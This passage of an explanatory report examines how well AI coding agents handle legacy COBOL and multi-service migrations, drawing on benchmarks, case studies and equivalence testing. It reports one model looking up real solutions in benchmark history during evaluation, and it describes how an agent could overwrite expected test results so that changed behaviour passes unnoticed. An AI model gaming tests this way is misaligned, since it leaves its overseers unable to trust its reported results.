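Every model scores lower on the private code than on the public code, but the best private score nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026. On average, the 2025 models lost about a third of their public score on private code, while the 2026 models lost less than a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6's drop could be due to chance, because the private scores have margins of error of about six points.

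Some published comparisons make the gap look much wider. Morph compares Claude Sonnet 4's private score of 9.1% with a public score of 42.7%, but the public score comes from a run with looser limits on cost and the number of steps. The table uses the capped 2025 public scores, as Scale does in its comparison for Claude Opus 4.1.

The 2026 scores may also be too high. Morph describes a report that the test environments included the project's full change history, so an agent could look up the real solution. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 21 of 100 sampled tasks. The maintainers of the test software closed the issue in March, but Scale has not published which version of the software produced each score.

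The private codebases are not legacy systems. They come from early-stage startups, which are unlikely to have programs from the 1980s, lost source code or rules whose authors retired long ago. Deng and colleagues list Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go as the benchmark's languages and acknowledge that Java and C++ are underrepresented. They also did not match the private tasks to public ones of equal difficulty, so the private tasks may just be harder. Their analysis of why agents fail covers only the public set, to avoid leaking the private code.

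The public tasks in SWE-bench Pro had faults too. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers marked 249 as broken. Some tests enforced requirements that the task description omitted and nobody could reasonably infer. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

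Scale has since published *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which drops 89 of the original 731 tasks and repairs 391 of those it keeps. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, according to Scale Labs, so the new version can hardly distinguish between the best models any more.

OpenAI's audit did not cover the private tasks, but Scale prepared them in much the same way as the audited ones, so faulty tests may explain some of those failures too. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had no score on the private set when Morph last checked, so 51.5% probably understates what current models can do with a startup's code. The comparison is only indirect evidence about systems like the insurer's.

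### Missing files and missing requirements

Strong models rarely failed on the public set because they edited the wrong file. Deng and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the failures by cause. Of Claude Opus 4.1's 689 failed attempts, GPT-5 attributed 257 to a wrong solution and only 25 to editing the wrong file. Running out of context was a bigger problem for Claude Sonnet 4, occurring in about a third of its failures.

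Morph sells a search helper that runs in a separate context window and passes only the relevant lines to the main model. In Morph's own tests in March 2026, the helper raised scores on the public set by only about two points, but it cut the time Claude Opus 4.6 needed by 28%. Better search could matter more on a million-line system, which has more irrelevant code to search through.

Removing written requirements had a much larger effect. Each task normally comes with requirements that people wrote for the benchmark and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests expect. When Deng and colleagues gave the agents only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%.

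In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements include the internal web address for submitting new records and a rule that the program must add new identifiers to the existing ones instead of replacing them. A competent developer new to the project could easily get both wrong without being told.

Deng and colleagues blame the drop largely on the tests, which reject some valid solutions, such as those that use a sensible but different function name. Old systems can be just as strict. The partner bank's programs accept a policy number only in characters 1 to 8 and would break if given an equally sensible layout. The drop is partly a flaw in the benchmark, but new code can fail for a similar reason when a system's interface requirements are undocumented.

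The normal SWE-bench Pro scores therefore measure what agents can do after someone has found and written down most of the missing requirements. At the insurer, finding and writing down those requirements may be the slowest part of the job.

Agents can sometimes notice when they are missing information. Scale's HiL-Bench tests whether they do this and ask useful questions. In October, the best model listed by Scale Labs scored 80%, and the second-best scored 67%. These results partly answer the practitioner's complaint that a model has no way to ask, but asking helps only if someone knows the answer.

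### What COBOL training adds

Public COBOL is scarce because most of it runs inside companies that do not publish their code. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub and kept 40,829 COBOL files after removing duplicates and unusable material. Many did not compile, often because copybooks were missing or the code used an old dialect. The researchers passed the compiler's error messages to GPT-4o, which tried up to three times to repair each file. This left 31,492 working programs, totaling about 38 million tokens.

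That is very little by the standards of model training. StarCoder2, a general coding model, was trained on more than three trillion tokens. At ten tokens a line, one company's million-line system would be about a quarter the size of Dau and colleagues' public collection.

The researchers made more training material by having GPT-4o translate Java programs into COBOL. After checking that a translation compiled, they had a model judge whether it did the same thing as the original. They then translated the COBOL back into Java and compared the two Java versions. They trained a model called COBOL-Coder on these pairs of programs, along with the GitHub code and textbook material.

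| Test | COBOL-Coder | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Short COBOL problems (COBOLEval): programs that compile | 73.95% | GPT-4o: 41.8% |
| Short COBOL problems (COBOLEval): correct programs | 49.33% | GPT-4o: 16.4% |
| Second set of COBOL problems (COBOLCodeBench): correct programs | 4.35% | No other model had a non-trivial score |
| Translating Java into COBOL: correct programs | 34.93% | General models: near zero |
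| Translating COBOL into Java: correct programs | 83.91% | Much larger general models: somewhat better |

With specialised training, a model wrote roughly three times as many correct programs as GPT-4o on the short problems. The models were much better at turning COBOL into Java than at writing COBOL, which is more encouraging for a company that wants to leave COBOL than for one that has to maintain it. Experienced COBOL developers ranked COBOL-Coder's output first on all the Java-to-COBOL tasks they judged.

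GPT-4o and the open models in the comparison are now old, and newer general models handle COBOL much better, as Smith reported. The results still show that a lack of examples was part of the problem and that more examples helped. A company's private language is harder because there is no public code to start from. The short problems also don't require knowledge of the company's own rules, so a model could write perfect COBOL and still break one, for example by choosing a policy number beginning with 7.

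### Why realistic test material is scarce

The same shortage makes it hard to tell how well any model handles production COBOL. Espinasse and colleagues found that public COBOL collections consist mostly of code ranging from algorithm exercises to specialised scripts, without the copybooks, indexed files and business logic typical of company systems. They also object to generating COBOL from Java, as Dau and colleagues did, because the result inherits the Java program's style and would not necessarily resemble old production code.

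The researchers instead have one AI agent write a clean, working COBOL program from a written specification. A second agent then makes it worse by adding features they found in real production code, including harmless old habits, poor practices such as tangled jumps, and constructions that are difficult to translate into a modern language. It continues until measures such as length and number of branches reach the levels of real programs.

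Espinasse and colleagues tried this on three programs from different areas of business. The method reliably produced valid COBOL and moved it towards realistic complexity, but it did not always preserve what the program was supposed to do. The complexity may also be of the wrong kind, because the agent adds it to reach a target, whereas real programs become complicated as people change them for particular reasons over decades.

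Artificial programs have another drawback as tests of missing knowledge. Each one begins with a specification, which lets researchers check an agent's answer but also means that nobody has forgotten why the program works as it does. To test agents on forgotten rules, researchers would need a real system whose history someone had reconstructed, and a company willing to let them publish the results.

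### Confidential code and the choice of model

Confidentiality can limit which models a company can use, even when its code is well documented and small enough to search. If the code cannot leave the company's computers, the company needs an open-weight model, which it can download and run there. In November, Morph collected the results that developers had reported for their models on the original public set of SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9%, and the best open-weight model scored 66.1%. Developers use different test set-ups and the task set has known faults, so the 24-point gap is a rough guide at best.

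Running a model in-house no longer takes much equipment. Morph describes a September test in which a team at imec, a Belgian research centre, ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on a single Nvidia H200 processor. With three different agent programs, the model solved between 28 and 33 of 64 selected SWE-bench Pro tasks. Each run of all 64 tasks cost about $10 in processor time. The insurer could afford to run such a model on its most sensitive code. For the customer portal, it could use a stronger outside model if its rules allowed that code to leave the company.

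## Whether agents can change several dependent services together

Suppose the insurer is running out of eight-digit policy numbers and switches to ten digits. This is a small change inside the batch job's repository. A developer or an agent widens one field in the copybook, recompiles the programs and updates their tests. Even if all those tests pass, the next nightly run can still cause problems in the other five components.

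| Component | What happens when the batch job starts writing ten digits |
|---|---|
| Customer portal | The login page rejects the new numbers because they don't have eight digits |
| Claims service | The numbers don't fit the eight-character column, so the load fails or the database cuts off the last two digits |
| Billing service | Any number above 2,147,483,647 is too large if the service stores it as a 32-bit integer |
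| Partner bank's file feed | The bank's programs take the first eight digits as the policy number and the last two as the product code |
| Regulatory report | Old policies can land in the wrong class of insurance, depending on where the insurer adds the extra digits |

The mainframe code doesn't show which way of extending the old eight-digit numbers to ten digits is safe. Adding two zeros on the left turns 12345678 into 0012345678. Billing still treats this as the same whole number, but the regulatory report now reads a 0 as the class of insurance. Adding the zeros on the right preserves the class, but the numbers no longer match billing's records.

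Components can also depend on behaviour that nobody promised. The billing service might start loading its extract at 5 a.m. because the file has always been ready by then. If converting the numbers makes the nightly run an hour longer, billing will load an incomplete file. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an even smaller change. Two servers signal to each other every five seconds, and each closes the connection if no signal arrives in time. If a developer changes the interval to ten seconds, servers still on the old version will drop their connections to servers on the new one during the release.

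The people who could spot such problems often work in other teams or companies. *Consumer-Driven Contracts*, an article on how connected services evolve, describes two ways to protect programs that read shared data: leaving room in the format for additions, and having each program check only the parts it uses. With either method, the provider still doesn't learn how others use the data, so the mainframe team may never find out that the report depends on the first digit.

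Releasing everything at once would avoid some of this, but the insurer can't do that because the mainframe and the bank's programs follow separate release schedules. Even a single service often runs on many servers, which companies update a few at a time to keep the service available.

### A change in four stages

The usual solution is to spread the change over several releases so that no two components have to switch together. Hodgson (2023) calls this expand/contract: developers first make the system support both formats, and they remove the old one only when every part supports the new one. For the policy number, the stages would be:

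1. Accept both formats. Developers update every program that reads policy numbers so that it can handle eight or ten digits. The batch job still writes eight.
2. Convert stored data. The insurer extends the numbers in the master file and in the three services' databases. For now, the batch job drops the extra zeros when it writes its extracts.
3. Switch the writers. The batch job starts writing ten digits.
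4. Remove the old format. Once no program writes eight digits and no stored record contains them, developers delete the code that handles them.

The middle two stages can swap places. AWS switches the writers before converting stored data, which works because every program can read both formats by then. It usually waits a few days between preparing the readers and switching the writers, and it checks that every server has the update, since a server without it would fail on the new data. If something goes wrong, AWS returns the writers to the old version before the readers.

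The insurer can go back to eight digits this way only until it issues the first number that needs all ten, such as 7312345678, which has no padding zeros to remove. The bank therefore has to be ready before then, however quickly an agent finishes the insurer's code.

Outside organisations can take a long time to adopt a change. When Medicare, the US health insurance programme, replaced its members' insurance numbers, CMS, the federal agency that runs it, planned a 21-month transition, from April 2018 to the end of 2019, during which it would accept either number in data exchanges. Two weeks before the transition ended, CMS told healthcare providers in a bulletin, *Medicare HETS 270/271* (2019), that it would then reject claims with the old number, with a few exceptions.

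### Sixty-four combinations

If each of the insurer's six components can be old or new, there are 2^6 = 64 combinations. Testing before and after the change covers two of them, all old and all new.

If the new versions handle only ten digits, the other 62 combinations can all fail, because the batch job and at least one reader use different lengths. If the new readers accept both lengths, all 32 combinations with the old batch job work, as does the fully updated system. In the remaining 31, the batch job writes ten digits while at least one reader still expects eight. A staged release avoids those 31 by updating the batch job last. Updating one component at a time takes the insurer through only seven combinations, including the start and the end.

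The master file and the three services' databases may also each be converted or not, which brings the total to 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, not counting conversions that stop halfway.

Failures are common enough to matter when old and new versions of software have to work together. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 failures that occurred only during upgrades of eight widely used systems. About two-thirds happened because the old and new versions were incompatible. Of these, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved messages between servers. Developers caught only 37% of the upgrade bugs before release, partly because ordinary tests run one version at a time.

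An upgrade can fail even when both versions work correctly on their own. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C et al., 2026) describes a bug in the database Cassandra in which a query correctly returned one row on each version alone, but returned two when the new version read data written by the old one.

Much of the testing for such faults is routine work that an agent could plausibly do. More than 80% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied would show up when two consecutive versions ran together or one after the other, and more than 70% needed only the projects' existing test workloads. But all the versions in that study belonged to the same product, and the insurer can't run the bank's programs to test them this way.

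### Wider identifiers at Google

Google has used a language model for a very similar change. Its advertising business had stored the ID numbers of users, merchants and campaigns as 32-bit integers and was going to run out, so it began moving to 64 bits. According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025), the IDs were hard to find in more than 500 million lines of code because most had the same type as any other whole number, and some programs turned them into text far from where they used them. Engineers found the places to change with search tools and scripts. The model then edited the code, automated checks compiled and tested it, and people reviewed and released it. In most cases the engineers had to undo at least some of the model's edits.

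*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the migration of 39 IDs over 12 months, in which three developers submitted 595 code changes. The model wrote 36% of the changes alone and drafted another 38% that people then edited. The developers estimated that the system halved the total time, but nobody timed the work, and they had helped to improve the system. An earlier manual migration of a single ID took about two years.

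The changes still needed 306 reviewers from 149 teams. For the two most widely used IDs, the teams also released the new code slowly and watched for harm. The AI system offered "no automation or benefits for this step", according to Ziftci and colleagues.

Google also had all the code in one repository with an index of references, which few companies with old systems have. This let the tools follow an ID through five links from one piece of code to the next. The insurer has no such index across its mainframe and three service repositories.

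### Two repositories that must change together

Two recent benchmarks test agents on changes that span separate repositories. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) contains 171 tasks built from real changes to 165 open-source repositories in 13 programming languages. In one task, a login program and a traffic gateway mishandle cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user signed in. The agent has to change both programs so that the login program keeps the cookies as a list and the gateway sends each one separately.

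The researchers confirmed this for every task by testing mixed versions. With two repositories, they ran the tests for the new behaviour on all four combinations of old and changed code. They kept a task only if those tests passed with both repositories changed and failed in the other three. For a system like the insurer's, the same check would take 64 runs.

Five models attempted the tasks using the same simple agent program, with a limit of 300 steps and $10 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.5% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.6%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.3%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 45.0% and GLM-5.3 Flash 43.9%.

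Inconsistency between repositories was the most common cause of failure for all five models. This category covers incompatible interfaces and data formats, and the build errors they cause. It accounted for 44.2% of failures for GPT-6.1 Sol, 41.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 40.7% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 29.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The paper's abstract gives 44.2% as if it applied to all the models, but the detailed analysis reports it only for GPT-6.1 Sol.

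Chen, Shi and colleagues also split the two-repository tasks so that the agent had to change only one repository at a time. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose by about six points, to 64.6%, and DeepSeek's rose by about nine, to 61.8%. Having to change both repositories made the tasks harder, but the models still failed more than a third of the split tasks. The split tasks still required some consistency, since a change to one repository had to fit the other.

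The benchmark gives the agent exactly the repositories that need changing, so it doesn't test whether the agent can identify them, which is one of the insurer's main difficulties. It also provides little evidence about larger groups of services, since only six of the 171 tasks involve more than two repositories.

### Finding the repositories that need changing

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) requires the agent to work out which repositories to change. Its 120 tasks, half of them bug fixes and half new features, come from 41 families of related open-source projects. Each task requires changes to two or three repositories, and the agent's workspace can contain up to 20 others that need no changes. The median number of these extra repositories is three, and 27 tasks have none.

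The researchers tested six models in seven configurations and sorted the failures into three groups. An agent could overlook a necessary change, recognise it but never make it, or edit every necessary repository and still get something wrong.

| Model and agent program | Tasks solved (%) | Failures: change overlooked (%) | Failures: change recognised but not made (%) | Failures: all repositories edited, result wrong (%) |
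|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | 42.5 | 37.7 | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 37.5 | 21.3 | 5.3 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.0 | 25.6 | 6.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 32.5 | 30.9 | 1.2 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 26.7 | 30.7 | 8.0 | 61.4 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 20.0 | 30.2 | 9.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 10.8 | 37.4 | 52.3 | 10.3 |

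The best configuration missed a necessary change in 26 of the 120 tasks (22%). One of these tasks came from Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, and required adding the same rule to its Go, Python and Ruby libraries. The agent decided that the task concerned only Go. It read the Python code for guidance but changed neither the Python nor the Ruby library. Partial success like this was common, and the same configuration got at least one repository right in 83% of tasks.

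Usually, though, agents found the right repositories and made a mistake in the code. In another Sentry task, the agent changed a sending program and a receiving program to pass the name of an error as plain text, when the task required a structured record. The two programs were compatible, and the agent's own tests passed because they contained the same mistake. An agent at the insurer could make a similar mistake by adding zeros on the left in both the batch job and the claims service. The two would still work together, but the regulatory report would put every old policy in class 0.

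### Better models and more access

Neither benchmark tracks successive generations of a model, so they can't show how quickly agents are improving at this work. They suggest that near-perfect scores on single-repository benchmarks don't carry over to it. Claude Opus 5 solves almost all the tasks in the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro but solved only 35% of those in WideSWE.

Some of that difference comes from the size of the tasks. The median reference solution in WideSWE changes 13 files and 416 lines. Even when the researchers scored each repository separately, Opus 5 got only 55% of the repositories right. The agent program also matters, as GPT-5.6-sol's solve rate was ten percentage points higher in Codex CLI than in Claude Code.

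Wang and colleagues also tested whether access to neighbouring repositories helps. On 89 tasks, they compared a single run with access to every repository against separate runs limited to one repository each. The single run solved 40% of the tasks, while the separate runs together solved 36% and made about three times as many calls to the model. The single run did better on new features (43% against 32%) but worse on bug fixes (34% against 45%).

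The individual runs help explain why. A separate run often succeeded in a necessary repository that the single run had left untouched (12 of 20 cases), but it rarely did better where the agent had tried and failed in the single run (5 of 53). But separate runs also lost useful information. In a task from Ansible, an automation tool, one program had to collect records from another. The agent that could see both programs used the right database table, while the agent that could see only one wrongly guessed the table and a field name.

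Searching outside code gives mixed results too. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 tasks in which the agent changes one Python repository but needs information from others. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex solved 46% of them, and 55% when told to use web search while coding. When the researchers added search tools to a different agent program, four of eight models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. None gained more than 4.5 points.

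In one failure, the agent searched for a newer version of the web framework Django and then wrote code that didn't suit the repository's older setup. Giving an agent the documentation for a current COBOL compiler could cause the same problem on a mainframe that still uses an older compiler.

### What a passing score leaves out

CrossSWE and WideSWE both grade the code only after the agent has finished changing all the repositories. Nobody is using the services, there is no database of old records to convert, and other teams don't have to review the changes or agree on a date. An agent could switch every component straight to ten digits and get full marks for a design that can fail in 62 of the 64 combinations. Code that also accepted the old format would score no higher unless the task asked for it.

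A few tasks do require changing several dependent services together. One in WideSWE involves gRPC, which programs use to call each other over a network. Its Java and Go versions handled timeouts of zero differently. The successful agent made the Java side send only positive values and made the Go side accept the zeros that older programs still send. This is the same principle as accepting both lengths of policy number.

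CrossSWE already has most of what a test of staged releases would need. The researchers use mixed versions only to choose the tasks, but they could also apply an agent's changes one repository at a time and check after each step that the old behaviour still works. For a task with two repositories, testing both orders would take only two extra runs. Testing the conversion of stored data would take more preparation, because someone would first have to fill the databases with realistic old records.

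## Whether rewritten code keeps the old system's behaviour

Instead of changing one field, the insurer might rewrite the whole batch job in Java. The new version should calculate the same premiums, update the same records and write the same extracts as the COBOL version. Behavioural equivalence means the new code produces the same results and stored data as the old code in every case that matters. Proving equivalence is harder than disproving it with one counterexample, because a proof must cover every case and nobody has a full list of cases for an old system.

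Tests would normally supply part of that list, but the batch job dates from 1987, so it may have no automated tests. The code would then be the only record of many rules. If the program charges no late fee on policies that began before 1994, for example, that could be a promise the insurer made to its regulator or a leftover from an old sales campaign, and the code wouldn't show which.

Other programs may also depend on the old system's faults. COBOL drops any decimal places that don't fit in a field, unless the programmer asked for rounding. For example, a yearly premium of $500 comes to $41.666... a month, which the batch job stores as $41.66. Twelve payments add up to $499.92, so the billing service adds eight cents to the last one. If the Java version rounds to $41.67, each payment is more accurate, but the billing service still adds the eight cents and the customer pays $500.12 a year.

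*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "broken-as-usual" for behaviour that departs from the product's original definition but has become part of the product over time. If a developer or agent corrects such a fault during a rewrite, the new code is no longer equivalent to the old code, even if it is better.

### Recording what the old system does

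A characterization test records what a program currently does, whether or not that is correct. A developer at the insurer could run the COBOL job on a few thousand policies, save the output file, and later check that the Java version produces the same file. Nobody needs to know why pre-1994 policies are exempt from the late fee. If the sample includes a late payer with such a policy, the saved file will contain both the exemption and the $41.66.

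Google calls these saved outputs "goldens". During its migration of identifiers from 32 to 64 bits, developers usually had to regenerate the goldens with special tools when the test code changed. The AI system that Ziftci and colleagues built could not run those tools, so some tests failed until a developer intervened.

Letting an agent regenerate the saved expected results would spare developers from updating them by hand, but in a rewrite it would create a worse problem by hiding changes in behaviour. If the Java version rounds premiums up where the COBOL version doesn't, and the agent overwrites the expected result with the Java output, the test will pass without revealing the difference. The insurer should take its expected results only from the COBOL version.

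Saved outputs also cover only the inputs somebody chose. Even well-maintained test suites miss many errors. *SWE-ABS*, which strengthened the tests in a popular bug-fixing benchmark, found that one in five AI solutions that had passed the original tests was wrong.

### Running both systems side by side

Production use includes inputs that developers wouldn't think to test. Companies therefore often run the old and new systems in parallel, checking them closely, until they trust the new one enough to switch. At the insurer, the COBOL and Java versions would process the same policies every night, and a third program would compare their output files. Only the COBOL output would go to the bank and the other services.

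Suppose the two versions agree on all of the million policies processed in one night. If they differed on a share *p* of policies, and the million were a random sample, the chance of seeing no difference would be (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about three in a million. But one night's work isn't a random sample of everything the job will ever do. A rule about 29 February affects no policies in November, however many the insurer compares. To test more of the rules that depend on the date, the insurer would have to keep both systems running through several quarter-ends and a year-end, or replay old input files if it has kept them.

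Stored data makes the comparison harder. If each version updates its own master file, one small difference in January can cause mismatches every night afterwards. The insurer could avoid this by giving the Java version a fresh copy of the COBOL master file each evening, but that wouldn't test whether the Java version can work from its own records for a year.

### Searching for branches that no test reaches

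Ferenczi and colleagues at American Express developed a way to find rare cases without waiting for them to occur. It looks for branches, the paths a program can take at a decision, such as the "yes" and "no" sides of an IF statement. A rule-based program translates the COBOL into Java, and AI helps with testing and with repairing the translator.

The method first makes both versions run on ordinary computers. Mocks, which are stand-ins that return made-up replies, replace the files, databases and other programs that the COBOL normally uses. The method then repeats these steps:

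1. Six search algorithms try different inputs and mock replies, and keep the ones that reach new branches. One covers every pair of values, for example, and another favours values that have opened new branches before.
2. When two rounds in a row find nothing new, an analysis tool looks for the condition that blocks the way to an unreached paragraph (a named block of COBOL code).
3. An AI agent proposes a change that opens the way, such as forcing a particular reply from a database or calling the paragraph directly. The method makes the same change in both versions.
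4. A fixed program compares the two versions. They must enter the same paragraphs, perform the same external operations in the same order and finish with the same values. The method keeps the change only if they agree and it reaches new branches.

When the versions disagree, the agent can repair the translator. The agent never decides whether the versions match.

The researchers tried the method on two open-source programs and a larger internal one that resembles American Express's production software.

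| Program | Lines of COBOL | Paragraphs reached | Branches reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBACT01C (open source) | 430 | 16 of 16 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| CBSTM03A (open source) | 924 | 24 of 25 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| Internal program | 4,114 | 135 of 142 | 397 of 432 (91.9%) |

The tests covered nearly all the paragraphs in both open-source programs but missed about a quarter of the branches in CBSTM03A, so the paper's abstract is wrong to describe that program's coverage as nearly complete without specifying paragraphs. On the internal program, the search algorithms alone reached 110 paragraphs, and the agent's changes made another 25 reachable. All six algorithms finished within two or three branches of each other, which suggests that more searching of the same kind would have added little.

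The Java and COBOL versions of the internal program matched in all 166 test runs after the method had found and repaired differences in data types, file order, end-of-file handling and other areas. The perfect score therefore applies to the repaired translator, and a company can't use it to estimate how often a first translation is right.

Reaching a branch once doesn't test every value that can pass through it. A yearly premium of $600 divides evenly into $50 a month, so a test with that premium would run the insurer's calculation but miss the rounding difference. Ferenczi and colleagues say their comparison could miss rounding differences between COBOL and Java, among other things. They also don't claim that the tests alone are enough for a company to approve a migration.

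Most of the 35 branches that the tests didn't reach in the internal program lay behind long chains of steps. To reach them, the mock files and database would have had to return an exact sequence of results. Some of an old system's rarest rules may be in branches like these. The tests also ran without the mainframe's surrounding software, so they largely leave open the objection that IBM's Thomas raised to COBOL translation.

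### Twelve features of a shopping-centre system

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much behaviour an agent preserves. In the study, Claude Code rewrote parts of a shopping-centre management system from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008, into C#. The original system has been in production for over 20 years and has more than 200 clients.

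The researchers chose six features from each of two modules. One module measures each shop's water and energy use and calculates the charges. The other handles purchasing, including suppliers, price negotiations and approvals. The 12 features contain about 36,000 lines of code. The researchers rated each feature's complexity by how many lines, methods and links to other classes (units of code) it had. The simple features mostly keep lists, such as the colours available for an item. The two most complex calculate consumption and manage purchase requests.

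Before the rewrite, Alves, who maintains the old system, went through the source and listed everything the new version had to preserve, which came to 160 business rules and 171 database operations. A rule might reject a code that already exists, and a database operation might save a new meter reading.

For each feature, the agent got a folder with the old source code, a template for the new project and written instructions. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a context window of a million tokens and received a single standard prompt to carry out the migration. It could reread files and revise its own work any number of times, but nobody gave it feedback. The new version used the same database as the old one, so there was no data to convert.

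After each session, Alves checked whether the new code applied every listed rule in the same way. Alves also ran both versions through the same tasks and compared what they stored in the database.

| Complexity | Features | Rules preserved | Database operations preserved | Equivalence | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 33 of 40 | 35 of 35 | 92% | 2 min 48 s | $1.66 |
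| Medium | 4 | 52 of 61 | 50 of 65 | 81% | 6 min 42 s | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 25 of 59 | 36 of 71 | 47% | 7 min 38 s | $10.23 |
| All | 12 | 110 of 160 | 121 of 171 | 70% | 4 min 54 s | $4.19 |

The 92% is the average of the two rates for simple features. Pooling their 75 items gives 91%. The abstract gives the cost of a complex feature as $10.28, but the costs of the two complex features average $10.23.

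All 12 rewrites took 59 minutes and cost $50.29, or about 15 cents per rule or operation. These figures exclude the time people spent listing the items and checking them afterwards. At ten minutes each, for example, 331 checks would take about 55 hours, and the agent's charge would be a small part of the total cost.

### What the agent left out

The agent left out 94 of the 100 items that didn't survive and wrote incorrect code for the other six.

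| Cause | Items |
|---|---|
| A neighbouring part of the feature was missing, such as data import or reports | 42 |
| A single database operation was missing | 22 |
| A single rule was missing | 20 |
| A connection to another module was missing | 10 |
| The new code was wrong | 6 |

The agent had the relevant source files, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of access. In the old purchasing module, saving a request can trigger an email to its approvers, and the request then waits for their approval. The new version saved the request without sending the email or waiting. The new screen might look fine in a quick demonstration, but the company would have lost a control on its spending.

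Whether a rule was kept depended on where it was in the old code as well as on the size of the feature. Three of the four medium-complexity features kept more than 90% of their rules, because the original developers had put those rules in well-organised classes. In the simple features, the lost rules were mostly in the code behind forms or depended on global settings. For example, the agent dropped a filter that hid invalid records in a list of brands, which was in the form that loads the list.

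The new code can also contain a rule but never apply it, a failure that someone who only searched the code for the rule could miss. The old system checks that no two mobile devices have the same identification number. The agent wrote that check correctly, but the code that adds or updates devices never calls it. Alves counted the rule as lost, while a second reviewer counted it as preserved.

That reviewer, a software engineer who had taken no part in the migration, rated all 160 rules independently. The two agreed on 149 of them (93%), and each counted 110 as equivalent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was a high 0.84. The study describes no second check of the database operations, the original list or the causes of failure, so those results depend on Alves alone.

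The 47% is a rough indication at best because it comes from only two complex features, both in one system. Another company's code could give a very different figure. Opus 4.6 is also well behind Anthropic's current models. The study deliberately limited the model to a single pass, and Alves and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounds of human feedback significantly improved equivalence. A newer agent that could compare the two databases and correct its own omissions would probably do better, although someone would still need to choose tasks that test the approval email.

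### The chance that everything survives

Even a much better agent could have trouble with a complete feature. The purchase request feature has 33 rules and 39 database operations, 72 items in all. If each survives a rewrite with probability 0.99, and the items are independent, the chance that all of them survive is:

0.99^72 ≈ 0.485

An agent that is right 99% of the time on each item would get the whole feature right only about 48% of the time. It would need to be right about 99.93% of the time on each item to have a 95% chance of preserving everything in the feature. Across all 331 items in the study, the 99% agent would have less than a 4% chance of getting every one right.

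The items probably don't fail independently, though. The largest group of failures in the study came from whole neighbouring parts that the agent left out, and each omission lost several items. Suppose the 72 items came in 12 groups of six, and each group had a 0.99 probability of surviving whole and otherwise failed whole. The chance of a perfect rewrite would then be 0.99^12, or about 89%. Each item would be as likely to fail as before, but fewer rewrites would have failures, and those that did would lose more items on average.

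If each of the 72 items has a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite, the chance that all of them survive is between 28% and 99%. It is 99% if the items always survive or fail together, and 28% if no two ever fail in the same rewrite. Real items also have different chances of surviving. For example, a validation written plainly in a class is more likely to survive than a filter in the code behind a form.

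Clustering also affects how easily someone notices a failure. Users will probably complain about a missing import screen on the first day, but a single lost filter could go unnoticed for months.

### Company migrations with a ready-made check

Large companies report much better results than the Visual Basic study did, but mostly on a different kind of work. Google's migration of 39 identifiers repeated the same basic edit. Most of the surrounding behaviour was supposed to stay the same, and Google already had tests for much of it.

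Ziftci and colleagues' system rejected any edited file if the model had only changed the spacing, if the code no longer compiled or if a regression test failed. The model made three attempts at each file, and the system picked one of the successful ones at random. Developers handled the files where all three attempts failed. Ziftci and colleagues also instructed the model to put identifiers above ten billion into the existing tests, so the tests would cover the range that the old code couldn't handle.

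*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports another large success at Google. The company's model helped migrate 5,359 files, with more than 149,000 lines of code, in three months. The migration was for JUnit, a framework for testing Java programs, and developers committed about 87% of the AI-generated code unchanged. That figure measures how often developers accepted the code, not whether it kept the old behaviour. If a migration rewrites the tests, a test can still pass after losing one of its checks, so a passing test is weaker evidence than usual.

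Neither project compared its method with another. Nikolov and colleagues say their broader account of Google's migrations is an experience report, not a research study.

Bloomberg offers a more useful comparison because it ran two campaigns with different checks, both described in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One moved C++ projects to a newer build system, the software that turns source code into a working program. The other changed how Python programs package the libraries they need. Both were meant to leave the programs' behaviour unchanged.

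For the C++ projects, the model only extracted information from the old build file, and the system generated the new one from fixed templates. The system then built the project and ran its unit tests before sending the change for review. For the Python projects, the model wrote the changes itself. The system checked the package and ran simple commands, such as printing the program's help text, but a wrong choice of library might not show up until after the team had deployed the program.

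| Outcome by 30 June 2026 | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
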